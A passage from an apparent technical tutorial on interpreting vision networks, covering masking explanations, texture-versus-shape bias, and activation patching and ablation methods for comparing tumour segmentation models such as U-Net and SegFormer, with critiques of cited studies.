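Jiang and colleagues then removed patches from each explanation one at a time, and kept reducing the resulting sets until the network's confidence fell below half of its original value. The reduced sets that keep confidence above a chosen threshold are sub-explanations. Suppose a network recognises a bird from its beak, wing and tail. If hiding the tail lowers its confidence only slightly, the beak and wing form a sub-explanation. They call a network compositional if it has many sub-explanations, and disjunctive if it needs only a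 few patches and can use any of several alternative sets, but quickly loses confidence when one patch in a set is missing.

These are the averages for eight of the networks over 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with the threshold for sub-explanations at 50%:

| Network | Explanations per image | Patches per explanation | Sub-explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 6.93 | 7.17 | 330 |
| ResNet50 | 6.76 | 7.28 | 297 |
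| ResNet50-C2 (newer training) | 11.01 | 5.94 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.28 | 6.14 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | 8.90 | 8.01 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | 8.95 | 7.72 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | 10.22 | 5.77 | 468 |
| LeViT-256, distilled | 12.59 | 5.50 | 254 |

Larger explanations can have more sub-explanations, since a set of eight patches has 254 smaller non-empty subsets and a set of six has 62. This size difference could account for part of Swin-T's total. It is a less convincing reason for ConvNeXt-T's total, because ConvNeXt-T's explanations are about as small as ResNet50-C2's but have over nine times as many sub-explanations.

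The results don't fully separate convolutional networks from transformers. ConvNeXt-T has no attention, but its results are close to those of the transformers. Distillation reduced the number of DeiT-S's sub-explanations by about 80% and made its results resemble those of a convolutional network.

### The effect of normalisation

Jiang and colleagues changed parts of ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T and retrained them to find out what made the models compositional. Smaller filters in ConvNeXt-T and smaller attention windows in Swin-T reduced the number of sub-explanations by about 40%. Changing the normalisation had a larger effect.

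Normalisation layers rescale activations to keep them in a steady range. Batch normalisation rescales each channel separately, using statistics from many images. Layer normalisation rescales all the channels for one image together, and group normalisation does this within groups of channels. ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T both use layer normalisation in their original designs. When Jiang and colleagues replaced it with batch normalisation in the versions with smaller filters and windows, sub-explanations fell by 78% in both models, from 3,090 to 673 in ConvNeXt-T and from 4,276 to 943 in Swin-T. With group normalisation, they rose to 7,477 and 7,039. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

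Jiang and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation lets a few channels with large activations dominate the prediction. They found such channels in the last block of the networks with batch normalisation, but did not switch them off to see whether they caused the effect. They also did not repeat the normalisation experiment with several random seeds. However, a drop of 78% in both designs is unlikely to be chance, because the standard deviation across seeds was at most about a third of the average in the five other networks they tested this way.

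A researcher who compares a U-Net that uses batch normalisation with SegFormer, whose encoder uses layer normalisation, could mistake an effect of normalisation for an effect of attention.

### Testing one network on another's regions

The number of sub-explanations doesn't show whether two networks use the same parts of an image. For this, Jiang and colleagues developed cross-testing. They produced a heatmap of the most important regions for one network, started from a fully blurred image, and restored the pixels in order of importance while recording a second network's confidence. If s is the second network's average confidence along the way, its score is

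$$\bar{s} = \frac{s - b}{t - b}$$

where b is its average confidence on fully blurred images and t its average confidence on the originals.

Swin-T scored 0.943 with its own heatmaps and 0.818 with ResNet50's. ResNet50 scored 0.926 with its own and 0.767 with Swin-T's. The difference in scores when swapping heatmaps was larger between ConvNeXt-T and VGG19. ConvNeXt-T scored 0.823 with VGG19's heatmaps, while VGG19 scored 0.651 with ConvNeXt-T's. Jiang and colleagues conclude that older convolutional networks use fewer features, and that newer networks can also use most of the features the older ones rely on.

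They also report that networks of the same type resemble each other most, though this is less clear in the individual scores. Swin-T did better with VGG19's heatmaps (0.824) than with those of DeiT-S, another transformer (0.788). Swin-T scores higher with DeiT-S (0.82) than with VGG19 (0.77) only after averaging both directions. The scores also depend on how well the heatmap method works for the first network, so small differences between pairs shouldn't carry much weight.

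### A later test with larger models

Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, criticised Jiang and colleagues' definition of a sufficient set because a set of patches can retain 90% of the original confidence without making the original class the network's top prediction. This can happen only if the network's original confidence was low, because a class with a probability above 0.5 always ranks first. The criticism applies more strongly to the sub-explanations, which need to retain only 50% of the original confidence. If the original confidence is 0.9, a reduced set can pass with 0.45, and another class could rank higher.

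Kelly and colleagues instead searched for a small set of pixels that was enough for the network to choose its original class when all other pixels were set to zero. They tested 15 models on 1,000 ImageNet images. The average set covered 5.4% of the image for EVA Giant, a transformer with about a billion parameters, and between 5.0% and 8.1% for three ConvNeXt models. It covered 13.4% to 14.4% for three ResNets and 23% to 25% for three Inception networks, which use an older convolutional design. Three standard vision transformers ranged from 9.9% to 15.6%, so one of them needed more of the image than any of the ResNets.

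Like Jiang and colleagues, Kelly and colleagues found that ConvNeXt differed markedly from older convolutional networks. But the models in Kelly and colleagues' study also varied in size and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

The pixel sets overlapped little, with an average Dice score of 0.287 between EVA Giant and ConvNeXt and 0.141 between EVA Giant and Inception. The second score is low partly because the sets differ in size. Even if a set covering 5.4% of the image lay entirely inside one covering 23%, their Dice score would be only 0.38. Kelly and colleagues also compared only one set per model and image, and two networks with different top-ranked sets could still share others.

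### Do convolutional networks prefer texture?

Masking shows where the evidence is, but a single patch can contain shape, texture and colour. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tried to separate these cues. They first showed convolutional networks silhouettes and line drawings, which have little or no texture. The networks did much worse than people, but the networks had never seen such pictures in training, so the result could reflect unfamiliarity rather than reliance on texture.

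Geirhos and colleagues therefore used style transfer, a method that repaints one image with the textures of another, to make 1,280 cue-conflict images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They showed these to people and to four convolutional networks and counted how often each chose the category of the shape ($n_s$) or of the texture ($n_t$), ignoring all other answers. The shape bias is

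$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

Shape bias was 95.9% for people, 22.1% for ResNet-50, and between 17.2% and 42.9% for the other three networks. But when Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the style of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category, its shape bias rose to 81%. Researchers have often used the original experiment as evidence about convolutional networks in general, but the retraining experiment shows that the same architecture can learn to prefer either texture or shape.

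Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, challenged the design of the experiment. The repainted images carry over colour and pieces of outline along with the texture, which fills the background as well as the object. People also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which could have steered them towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports the point about backgrounds. Removing the texture around the object raised the models' shape bias, even though the object's shape stayed the same.

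Burgert and colleagues also distinguish between preferring a cue when two conflict and relying on it in ordinary images. To measure reliance, they weakened one cue at a time and recorded how much of its accuracy each network kept. They cut the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt global shape, used a 6 × 6 grid for local shape, smoothed the surfaces while preserving strong edges to weaken texture, and removed colour by converting the image to greyscale. They tested 20 people and 12 networks on photographs from 16 categories. The table gives accuracy as a fraction of accuracy on the original photographs:

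| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.965 | 0.763 | 0.979 | 0.999 |
| ResNet50, basic training | 0.832 | 0.276 | 0.795 | 0.924 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 0.943 | 0.618 | 0.867 | 0.948 |
| EfficientNet | 0.870 | 0.240 | 0.892 | 0.987 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.938 | 0.606 | 0.910 | 0.961 |
| ViT | 0.930 | 0.636 | 0.921 | 0.977 |
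| Swin | 0.924 | 0.713 | 0.906 | 0.941 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, but they did not weaken the cues by equal amounts. When they measured similar settings on 800 images, the smoothing left 52% of the texture by their measure, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. Accuracy may have dropped more for local shape partly because that cue was weakened more. Comparisons within a column are safer, because every network received the same images. Modern training more than doubled the accuracy that ResNet50 kept under the 6 × 6 shuffle, bringing it close to ViT. EfficientNet lost less accuracy than either version of ResNet50 when texture was weak, as Heng and colleagues' suggestion would predict, but the difference is small and the task was to recognise objects rather than materials.

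The cues a network relies on also depend on the data. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet50s from scratch on medical and satellite images and found that the networks relied more on colour in most of the medical datasets and more on texture in the satellite ones. Brain MRI has no colour, so we can't infer from this result or the one for photographs which cue a tumour segmentation network would use.

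*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found further problems with cue conflict. A network that identifies the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has the same shape bias as one that identifies them in 80% and 20%. When convolutional networks could choose from all their labels, they identified the shape in only 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in only 21%. People also often disagreed about the textures.

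Kim and colleagues made 6,000 new images that show shape and texture separately, and scored each cue by the average of 1/r, where r is the rank of the correct label among all the network's predictions. Texture made up 0.49 of ResNet-50's total score, compared with a texture preference of 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. Swin was more sensitive to shape than a plain ViT, although the cue-conflict test had suggested that it had a weaker preference for shape. However, Kim and colleagues used different categories for shape and texture, such as clocks and strawberries, and chose each because people and networks could recognise it from that cue. Other categories could raise or lower the 0.49.

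The original claim therefore holds for certain networks on one set of repainted images, but not for convolution in general. Anyone testing a U-Net and a SegFormer for such preferences would need to train both on the same scans with the same augmentations, since a difference in their preferences could otherwise come from the training rather than the architecture.

### Editing one property at a time

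Penzel and Denzler used image-editing models that follow written instructions, such as an instruction to make someone's hair grey. By increasing the strength of the instruction in steps, they produced a series of images running from the original to the full edit. They then measured how much a classifier's output F changed along the series:

$$\mathbb{E}_X\big[|\nabla_X F(I_x)|\big] \approx \frac{1}{|\mathfrak{X}|}\sum_{x \in \mathfrak{X}} |\nabla_x F(I_x)|$$

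X is the edited property, $\mathfrak{X}$ is the set of steps, and $I_x$ is the image at step x. A score of 0.01 means the output changes by an average of one percentage point per step. Because random fluctuations can also produce a high score, Penzel and Denzler compared the observed score with the scores from 10,000 random reorderings of the outputs.

Researchers trained eight architectures to tell young faces from old ones and greyed the hair in one test photograph. In all eight, the version pretrained on ImageNet reacted more strongly than the version trained from scratch. The scratch-trained Swin was only 50.25% accurate, about the same as guessing, so we can infer little about Swin as an architecture from its weak reaction.

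A second experiment used simple compositing instead of a generative model. In a skin-cancer dataset, many photographs of harmless moles show coloured patches beside the mole. Penzel and Denzler trained four architectures with and without these photographs, then gradually blended patches into ten images of melanomas. The networks trained with patches had sensitivity scores of 0.00531 for ResNet18, 0.00495 for EfficientNet, 0.00519 for ConvNeXt and 0.00208 for ViT. Without patches in training, all four scores were at least eight times lower. ViT was less sensitive than the others, but the training data made a much bigger difference than the architecture.

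Generative edits can look more natural than masks, but their quality depends on the editing model. If grey hair and wrinkles often occur together in its training data, it may add wrinkles when asked for grey hair, and an age classifier might then react to the wrinkles. Penzel and Denzler found that some of their own edits failed, and they recommend inspecting the images. Hair colour is easy to check, but an edited tumour would need a radiologist.

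### Same region, different processing

Suppose masking shows that a U-Net and SegFormer both need the rim and the interior of a tumour to label it correctly. They could still combine the two differently. One network's confidence might be the average of the evidence from each part, and the other's might be the product:

| Visible | Averaging network | Multiplying network |
|---|---|---|
| Rim and interior | 1 | 1 |
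| Rim only | 0.5 | 0 |
| Interior only | 0.5 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

With a 90% threshold, both networks have the same minimal explanation, the rim and the interior together. Counting sub-explanations distinguishes them, because either part alone keeps the averaging network at 50%.

Masking cannot distinguish two averaging networks if one responds to the brightness of the rim and the other to its sharpness, because hiding the rim removes both. To tell them apart, the researcher would have to blur the rim without changing its average brightness. In a real example from Kelly and colleagues, EVA and a large ConvNeXt had pixel sets of similar size and position on a photograph labelled "home theater", but EVA classified it as a home theater and ConvNeXt as a television.

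Changing the image can also provide evidence about a network's algorithm. If a network finds a tumour's boundary and fills it in, erasing a short stretch of it might cause the predicted region to spread into healthy tissue. A network that classifies each pixel by its surroundings should make errors mainly near the gap. If the U-Net's mask spreads and SegFormer's does not, they probably use different algorithms. If both do, they may still compute the boundary differently, and testing this requires changing their internal activations.

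### Are masked images too unnatural?

Hospital scans do not have black squares in them. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) reports that blacking out pixels pushes classifiers towards unrelated classes and interferes with their use of the visible parts. With LIME, a common method that finds important regions by hiding parts of the image, the resulting explanations were indistinguishable from random ones. A network might therefore fail because it handles black squares badly, not because it needed what was underneath. (Replacing activations inside a network can cause a similar problem.)

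The same work proposes dropping the hidden patches from a vision transformer's input, which greatly reduces the bias. This helps when studying a single transformer but makes comparisons with convolutional networks less fair, because they need a complete grid of pixels and so would need a different intervention. SegFormer also needs a complete grid because it has 3 × 3 convolutions between its attention layers.

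Another reply is to repeat the experiment with a different mask, as Jiang and colleagues did for four networks by replacing the blur with a uniform grey. The number of sub-explanations fell from 7,268 to 1,374 for Swin-T and from 5,360 to 769 for ConvNeXt-T, but only from 297 to 234 for ResNet50. Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T still had the most, although their lead was much smaller. Swin-T's explanations needed more patches than ResNet50's with blur (8.01 against 7.28) but fewer with grey (6.99 against 7.65), so the finding that transformers need larger explanations depends on the mask.

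Kelly and colleagues accept that almost all their masked images are unlike the training data, and treat the size of a pixel set as a sign of how well a model copes with this. They cite earlier work in which the sets almost always overlapped the human-drawn outline of the object, and conclude that the models were not responding to arbitrary pixels. But if size measures tolerance of masking, it can't also be a clean measure of how much evidence a network needs, so Inception's large sets could reflect either one.

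A control can help separate the effect of losing the rim from the effect of the mask itself. The researcher would hide the rim of a tumour and, in a separate test, an area of the same size and shape elsewhere in the scan, at a similar distance from the pixels whose labels are being studied. If the U-Net's labels change equally in both cases, the mask itself is probably responsible. If they change much more when the rim is hidden, the U-Net relies on the rim, and the researcher can compare that extra change with SegFormer's.

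## Changing activations inside a segmentation network

Even if masking shows that the U-Net and SegFormer both rely on a tumour's rim, the two networks may process it in different layers and pass information about it to the output by different routes. To trace these routes, a researcher changes activations partway through a run and lets the later layers compute the output from the changed values.

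### Ablation

Let I be an image, h(I) a component's activation on that image, and D(I) a number that summarises the output, such as the average score for "tumour" in some region. If the researcher replaces h(I) with a value v, the output becomes D(I | do(h = v)). The "do" marks a deliberate change, as opposed to a case where h happens to equal v. The effect is

$$\Delta = D(I) - D(I \mid \mathrm{do}(h = v))$$

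Zero, mean and resampled ablation differ only in the choice of v:

$$v_{\text{zero}} = 0, \qquad v_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} h(I_n), \qquad v_{\text{resampled}} = h(I')$$

The mean covers N images from a dataset, and I′ is a single other image. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) lists another variant that takes v from a run on a noisy copy of the input.

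Zero ablation tests whether the output depends on an activation being nonzero, which isn't quite what most researchers want to know. A channel might have a value near 5 on every scan, with or without a tumour, and later layers might depend on that constant. Setting it to zero could ruin the mask even though the channel carries no information about tumours. Mean ablation would keep the value near 5 and leave the mask almost unchanged. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes mean ablation as slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for an activation.

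Mean ablation tests whether the output depends on how the activation varies from image to image. On aligned brain scans, a separate average for each position keeps the typical anatomy, such as the edge of the skull, while a single average for the whole channel removes that too. Resampled ablation tests whether the output depends on what is particular to this image. Its result depends on which image is used as I′, so the researcher should repeat it with many different ones.

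All three test necessity, meaning whether the network needs the component to produce its usual output. A small effect does not prove that the component is idle. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) points out that if two components do the same job, removing either one may change little, while removing both changes a lot.

### Patching in both directions

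Resampled ablation is much more informative when the two images differ in only one respect. Let C be a clean scan with a tumour and A an altered copy in which healthy tissue replaces the tumour. The researcher runs the network on both scans, saves the activations, and then copies a component's activation from one run into the other.

Copying from C into A tests whether the clean activation is sufficient to bring the tumour label back. Copying from A into C tests whether it is necessary to keep the label. Heimersheim and Nanda's names for these are denoising and noising, but "restoring" and "breaking" describe them more directly. The fraction of the gap that each closes or opens is

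$$r_{\text{restore}} = \frac{D(A \mid \mathrm{do}(h = h(C))) - D(A)}{D(C) - D(A)}$$

$$r_{\text{break}} = \frac{D(C) - D(C \mid \mathrm{do}(h = h(A)))}{D(C) - D(A)}$$

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the restored fraction can exceed 1 or fall below 0, and that it becomes unreliable when the network's outputs for the two images are nearly the same.

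The two directions can give opposite answers about the same component. Suppose one channel responds to a tumour's bright rim and another to its dark centre, and neither feeds into the other:

| Patch to the rim channel alone | Network needs both channels | Network needs either channel |
|---|---|---|
| Restore it in the altered run | Tumour label stays absent | Tumour label returns |
| Break it in the clean run | Tumour label disappears | Tumour label stays |

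A researcher would miss both channels in the first network by only restoring activations, and both channels in the second by only breaking them.

Even a fully restored label can be uninformative. Restoring all 64 channels of the U-Net's last layer always brings back the clean mask, because those activations already contain the results of every earlier step. Patching also reveals only components that respond to the difference between the two images. A component that identifies the picture as a brain scan has nearly the same activation in both runs, so copying it changes almost nothing, even if the network needs it.

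### Paths and steering

The U-Net's encoder computes its 64 × 64 grid once and sends it both to the next convolutions and, through a skip connection, to the decoder. Patching the grid changes what both receive. Path patching changes the grid along only one connection, which tests whether a component has its effect through that connection. Patching a component is the same as patching all of its outgoing connections at once, as *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) sets out formally.

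In a transformer, where each component adds its contribution to a running sum, the researcher can build the input to component j from a mixture of the two runs:

$$\text{input}_j = \sum_i \big( s_{ij}\, r_i(C) + (1 - s_{ij})\, r_i(A) \big)$$

Here $r_i$ is the contribution of an earlier component i, and $s_{ij}$ is 1 if the connection from i to j carries the clean version and 0 if it carries the altered one. The U-Net's decoder stacks its inputs instead of adding them, so the researcher replaces only the channels that arrived by the skip connection.

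In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) used this formula to search vision transformers for circuits, small sets of connections that account for a behaviour. Their method starts with every connection clean, switches one at a time to its altered version, and leaves it altered if the output hardly changes. They report circuits up to ten times sparser than those found by earlier methods. They select connections by the difference between class scores but evaluate the finished circuit by its classification accuracy, so they don't test it on the same measure used to select it.

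Steering replaces h with

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha v$$

where v is a direction and α a strength. For example, v could be the average activation on scans with tumours minus the average on scans without. Steering tests whether movement along v changes the output as predicted. If a large α makes the network label healthy tissue as tumour, the later layers can respond to that direction, but the network may never use it on ordinary scans. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes steering as fragile, because its effects depend heavily on the layer, the strength, the inputs and the architecture.

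Steering can also remove a direction. Żukowska and colleagues did this to counter typographic attacks, in which a word written on a picture makes a model misclassify it. At each image patch p they calculated how far the activation pointed along the attack's direction, and subtracted that amount if it was positive:

$$c_p = \frac{\langle h_p, v_p \rangle}{\|v_p\|^2 + \varepsilon}, \qquad \tilde h_p = h_p - \alpha\,\text{ReLU}(c_p)\, v_p$$

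The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. With α = 1, the activation keeps everything except its component along $v_p$.

### Designing a segmentation case study

A study of a tumour segmentation network could proceed as follows.

1. State a hypothesis that could turn out to be false. *Medical Image Segmentation Review* (2022) gives the usual account of the U-Net, in which the deep layers provide information about what is in the image and the skip connections about where it is. This suggests that restoring the deepest layer will affect the inside of a tumour more than its edge, and that restoring the skip connections will do the reverse.

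2. Pair images that differ in one object. Żukowska and colleagues used photographs from which software had cut out the main object and filled the gap with plausible background. In a medical dataset the expert's mask already gives the outline. A radiologist should check the filled area, and also the tissue around it, since a large tumour pushes its surroundings aside and leaves traces outside the mask.

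3. Choose the region and the output measure before seeing any results. For this hypothesis, the regions would be the interior of the expert's mask and a narrow band along its edge. They should come from the expert's mask, because a region taken from the network's own mask would move with every intervention.

4. Choose the components. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large ones, such as whole layers, then dividing those that matter into smaller parts, and only then testing individual paths.

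5. Intervene in both directions and record the score of each class separately.

6. Run controls. Copying an image's activations into a second run on the same image should change nothing, or there is a mistake in the code. Activations from an unrelated scan show how much of the effect comes from disruption alone, which matters because later layers can compensate for a change and patched activations can form combinations that no real image produces. Filling in a patch of healthy tissue shows how the network reacts to the editing. Scores for other tissues show whether the effect is specific to the tumour.

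7. Test the finding on new images, with tumours of other sizes and in other places, and report how often the effect appears as well as its average.

At the last stage, the researcher can also test the whole hypothesis at once. If a set of components is supposed to produce the mask without the others, then giving every other component its altered activation in the clean run should leave the mask intact. Barez and colleagues note that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at the same time, and typically explain 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour.

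Testing every component separately takes a run for each. Attribution patching avoids this by estimating the effects from the slope of the output measure:

$$D(C) - D(C \mid \mathrm{do}(h = h(A))) \approx \frac{\partial D}{\partial h} \cdot \big(h(C) - h(A)\big)$$

According to Barez and colleagues, the version of this method for connections can score all of them with only two forward passes and one backward pass. But the estimate assumes that the output responds linearly, so the researcher should confirm the highest-scoring components by patching them.

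### Effects that the Dice score hides

For a segmentation network, a suitable output measure is the average difference between the object's score and the background's score over a region R:

$$D_R = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{x \in R} \big( a_{\text{object}}(x) - a_{\text{background}}(x) \big)$$

The network computes the scores $a_k(x)$, often called logits, for each pixel $x$ before the softmax. Where the difference is positive, the network scores the object higher than the background.

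The Dice score depends only on which class scores highest at each pixel. If an ablation lowers the tumour class's margin from 4 to 1 at every pixel of a tumour, every pixel keeps its label and the Dice score doesn't change. A second ablation that lowers the margin by only 1.5 more would then remove the whole tumour from the prediction, and would appear to be the only one that mattered. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this problem for any measure with a threshold. The same problem arises when Cirillo and colleagues patch each feed-forward module of a vision transformer that classifies pictures of sound. They plot the scores for "vacuum cleaner" and "rain", but attribute the prediction to a module only if patching it changes which class scores highest, so they would not attribute it to a module that closes half the gap.

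Probabilities have a milder form of the same problem. With two classes, adding 2 to the logit difference raises the object's probability from 27% to 73% if the difference starts at −1, but only from 98.2% to 99.8% if it starts at 4.

The score difference can also mislead, because it can rise when the background's score falls. Any patch that damages the network enough to make all classes score alike brings the difference to zero, which counts as an improvement on the altered image. The fifth step above therefore records each class separately. In an average over a region, a rise on one side of a tumour can cancel out a fall on the other, but a map of the change at each pixel would show both. Dice is still worth reporting at the end, because a doctor uses the mask and not the scores.

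### Skip connections and a worked example

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes that a U-Net's skip connections bypass its low-resolution layers. If a researcher restores the deepest layer's activations in the altered run, the skip connections still deliver activations computed from the image without the tumour.

Imagine a small U-Net with just one skip connection, so that its decoder has only two inputs. The object-minus-background difference in the tumour region is 4 on the clean image and −2 on the altered one, a gap of 6. Restoring the deepest layer raises it from −2 to 1, which recovers 3/6 of the gap. Restoring the skip connection raises it to 2.5, which recovers 4.5/6:

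| Deepest layer | Skip connection | Difference | Fraction recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered | Altered | −2 | 0 |
| Clean | Altered | 1 | 0.5 |
| Altered | Clean | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| Clean | Clean | 4 | 1 |

The two fractions can add up to more than 1, here 1.25, because each one measures the effect of a patch while the other input is still altered. Restoring the deepest layer adds 3 when the skip connection is altered but only 1.5 when it is clean. Part of the information about the tumour may reach the decoder by both routes, so the second copy adds less than the first. If the decoder responded only when both inputs were clean, each fraction would be 0, but the two patches together would still recover the full output. The fractions are guaranteed to sum to 1 only if the patches together restore the clean output and their effects are additive.

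The same table also shows the effect of altering each input in the clean run. When the deepest layer is altered and the skip connection is left clean, the difference is 2.5, a loss of 1.5, or a quarter of the gap. When the skip connection is altered instead, the difference is 1, a loss of half the gap. Restoring the deepest layer alone can recover half of the gap, but altering it alone loses only a quarter.

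If every pixel in the region has these same values, the last three rows of the table all produce the same mask there. Dice would show a full recovery from either patch and no loss from breaking either input. The table also helps to rule out the possibility that the patches merely damage the network's output. A patch that gave both classes the same score would move the difference from −2 to 0 and appear to recover 0.33 of the gap. Both patches recover more than that, though the researcher should still check that the tumour's own score has risen.

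The standard U-Net's decoder receives five inputs: four skip connections and the bottleneck output. Restoring all five must reproduce the clean output exactly, which makes this a useful software test. SegFormer's decoder also takes several inputs, the vectors from all four stages, so restoring only the last stage leaves the first three altered. Within a stage, residual additions carry earlier contributions past any single block.

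Several studies have measured how much skip connections matter by training networks without them. In *Analysis of Information Flow Through U-Nets* (2021), a U-Net without its top skip connection produced reasonable masks after 1,000 rounds of training, while one without its top two had not yet learned to produce masks. *Narrowing the semantic gaps in U-Net with learnable skip connections* (2023) reports that a U-Net with no skip connections did worse than the standard one on skin lesions but about as well on colon tissue and abdominal organs. A version with only one skip connection did best on abdominal organs. *A Unified Framework for U-Net Design and Analysis* (2023) removed the connections by sending zeros along them, and performance dropped significantly.

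Like Wald and colleagues' retraining, these experiments don't show how much a network trained with the connections depends on them. The variation between datasets is also a reason not to expect the fractions from brain tumours to hold for other organs.

### Channels, patches, heads and latents

To intervene on a convolutional channel, the researcher replaces its whole grid of values and leaves the other channels unchanged. In the U-Net's deepest layer, this means replacing 256 of the 262,144 activations. In an encoder layer that feeds a skip connection, the researcher must also choose whether to change the copy that goes to the deeper layers, the copy that goes across the skip connection to the decoder, or both.

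A researcher intervenes on a spatial patch by replacing all the channels at certain positions. The positions that matter may extend well beyond the object. Each position in the U-Net's 16 × 16 grid depends on up to 140 × 140 pixels, and neighbouring positions are 16 pixels apart, so changing one pixel can affect up to 9 × 9 = 81 of the 256 positions. Restoring only the positions over a small tumour would leave many others altered. SegFormer's first block can spread the change to every position through attention.

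Huang and Chang (2025) show in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* how much the effect of changing activations depends on the layer. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles that filled whole image patches, which it did with 100% accuracy. They then paired an image of two objects with a copy that lacked one of them, and measured the difference between the scores for "2" and "1". Copying the missing object's activations into the run on the altered image changed the answer from 1 to 2, but only in early layers. Copying the CLS token, the extra vector used for classification, changed the answer only in the final layers.

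In the middle layers, Huang and Chang copied the activations of the object that appeared in both images from the two-object run into the one-object run. Unexpectedly, this changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though the copied activations came from the same object. By that stage, the object's activations evidently contained some information about the rest of the picture. That information was imprecise. When the clean image had three objects and the altered copy had one, copying the remaining object's activations raised the answer to 2 but never to 3. Huang and Chang found the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images, all with one trained model.

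They also trained simple classifiers to read the total count from the activations. Classifiers trained on the object patches became more than 90% accurate only in the final layers, where patching the objects no longer affected the answer. A researcher looking for where a network stores a tumour's size could likewise choose the layer where a classifier is most accurate, even though patching the tumour there no longer affects the output.

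Intervening on an attention head takes a little more care, because the block mixes the heads' outputs before adding them to the running sum. Kadem and Zheng write the operation as

$$\text{MultiHead}(Q, K, V) = \text{Concat}(\text{head}_1, \ldots, \text{head}_n)\, W^O$$

The researcher replaces one head's numbers in the stacked vector before it is multiplied by $W^O$. Each block in SegFormer's first stage has only one head, so ablating it removes all of the block's attention, whereas in the last stage seven other heads remain. The researcher can also patch a head's attention weights while keeping its values, which tests where the head gathers information from rather than what it gathers.

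For a latent of a sparse autoencoder, the researcher changes its activation from $h_i$ to $\tilde h_i$ and adds the difference back to the network's original vector x:

$$\tilde x = x + (\tilde h_i - h_i)\, w_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the latent's column in the decoder matrix $W_{dec}$. Setting $\tilde h_i$ to zero ablates the latent, copying it from another run patches it, and multiplying it by a constant steers it. Passing the autoencoder's whole reconstruction to the next layer is simpler, but it also introduces the reconstruction error, so it needs a control run with no latent changed. Each position has its own vector, so a researcher can change a latent only over the tumour. Ahmed and colleagues changed latents at one middle layer of their segmentation networks and varied the strength of the change.

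### A patching study of a video transformer

*Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (Chereddy, 2026) used this kind of analysis to propose a circuit in a 12-layer video vision transformer trained to name human actions. Chereddy used two ten-second clips of bowling, one in which the ball hits the pins and one in which it rolls into the gutter. The model correctly labelled both "bowling", so Chereddy tested whether it represented the difference in outcome internally and which components produced that representation.

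A simple classifier using the CLS token's activations could distinguish the two clips with 100% accuracy at every layer. Chereddy dismissed this result because the classifier could have used any superficial difference between the clips. The size of the difference between the two sets of activations was more informative, rising from about 75 at layer 5 to over 250 at the last layer. Chereddy interprets this rise as the network amplifying a signal about the outcome. But activations in a transformer often grow with depth as each block adds to the running sum, so part of the rise may be unrelated to the bowling outcome.

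Chereddy then zeroed the 10% of tokens (313) that contributed most to the "bowling" score. The score fell only from 17.00 to 16.66 for the strike and from 16.52 to 16.50 for the gutter ball. Chereddy concludes that the outcome circuit operates independently of the classification. The ablation doesn't test this directly, because Chereddy measured its effect on the classification and not on the outcome signal.

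In the main experiment, Chereddy copied activations from the strike run into the gutter run, one attention or feed-forward (MLP) block at a time, and measured how far this moved the last layer's activations towards those of the strike:

| Layer | Attention block | MLP block |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54.41% | 60.17% |
| 5 | 50.22% | 57.49% |
| 6 | 43.62% | 49.11% |
| 7 | 40.38% | 42.55% |
| 8 | 37.72% | 42.10% |
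| 9 | 44.43% | 58.66% |
| 10 | 47.61% | 43.39% |

The MLP block had the larger effect in six of the seven layers, by 2 to 14 percentage points. Chereddy concludes that attention gathers evidence and MLPs combine it into a concept of success. The averages, 45% for attention and 50% for MLPs, are too close to establish these separate roles, and the percentages don't measure what kind of information a block adds. The 14 figures add up to 672%, so, like the fractions in the U-Net example, they cannot be shares of the outcome signal.

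The measure can also overstate recovery. It divides the length of the change caused by the patch by the length of the original difference between the clips, and uses direction only to set the sign. A patch that moved the activations 60% as far, but almost at right angles to the original difference, would still count as 60% recovery. The experiment also measures recovery in the last layer's activations, not the class scores, so it cannot show that the outcome signal affects the model's output.

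Chereddy acknowledges that the findings come from one pair of videos and one model, and that the circuit could depend on details such as the background. The two clips were separate recordings, so they differed in more than where the ball went. A useful control would be patching in activations from a second gutter ball filmed in a different alley. If that moved the last layer just as far, the percentages would reflect a change of video rather than outcome.

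## When interventions mislead and how to compare them fairly

When Chereddy copied one block's activations from the strike run into the gutter run, the later layers received a combination of activations that neither video produces by itself. Ablation has the same side effect. Setting one U-Net channel to zero while the others keep their usual values may create a combination that no scan produces. The network still computes a mask from it, possibly by steps that play no part in segmenting real scans.

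### Activations outside the natural range

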